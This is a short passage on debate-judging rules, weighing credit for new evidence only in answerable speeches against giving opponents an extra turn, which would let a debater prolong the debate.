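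The simplest fix is to credit new evidence only in speeches that the opponent can still answer, and to judge the last speech on how well it responds to the evidence and arguments already presented. A debater who doesn't find the decisive evidence until the last speech then gets no credit for it. Giving the opponent an extra turn whenever new evidence appears would let the judge hear both the evidence and the reply, but the debate would no longer have a fixed length, and a debater could prolong it by releasing one new fact at a time.
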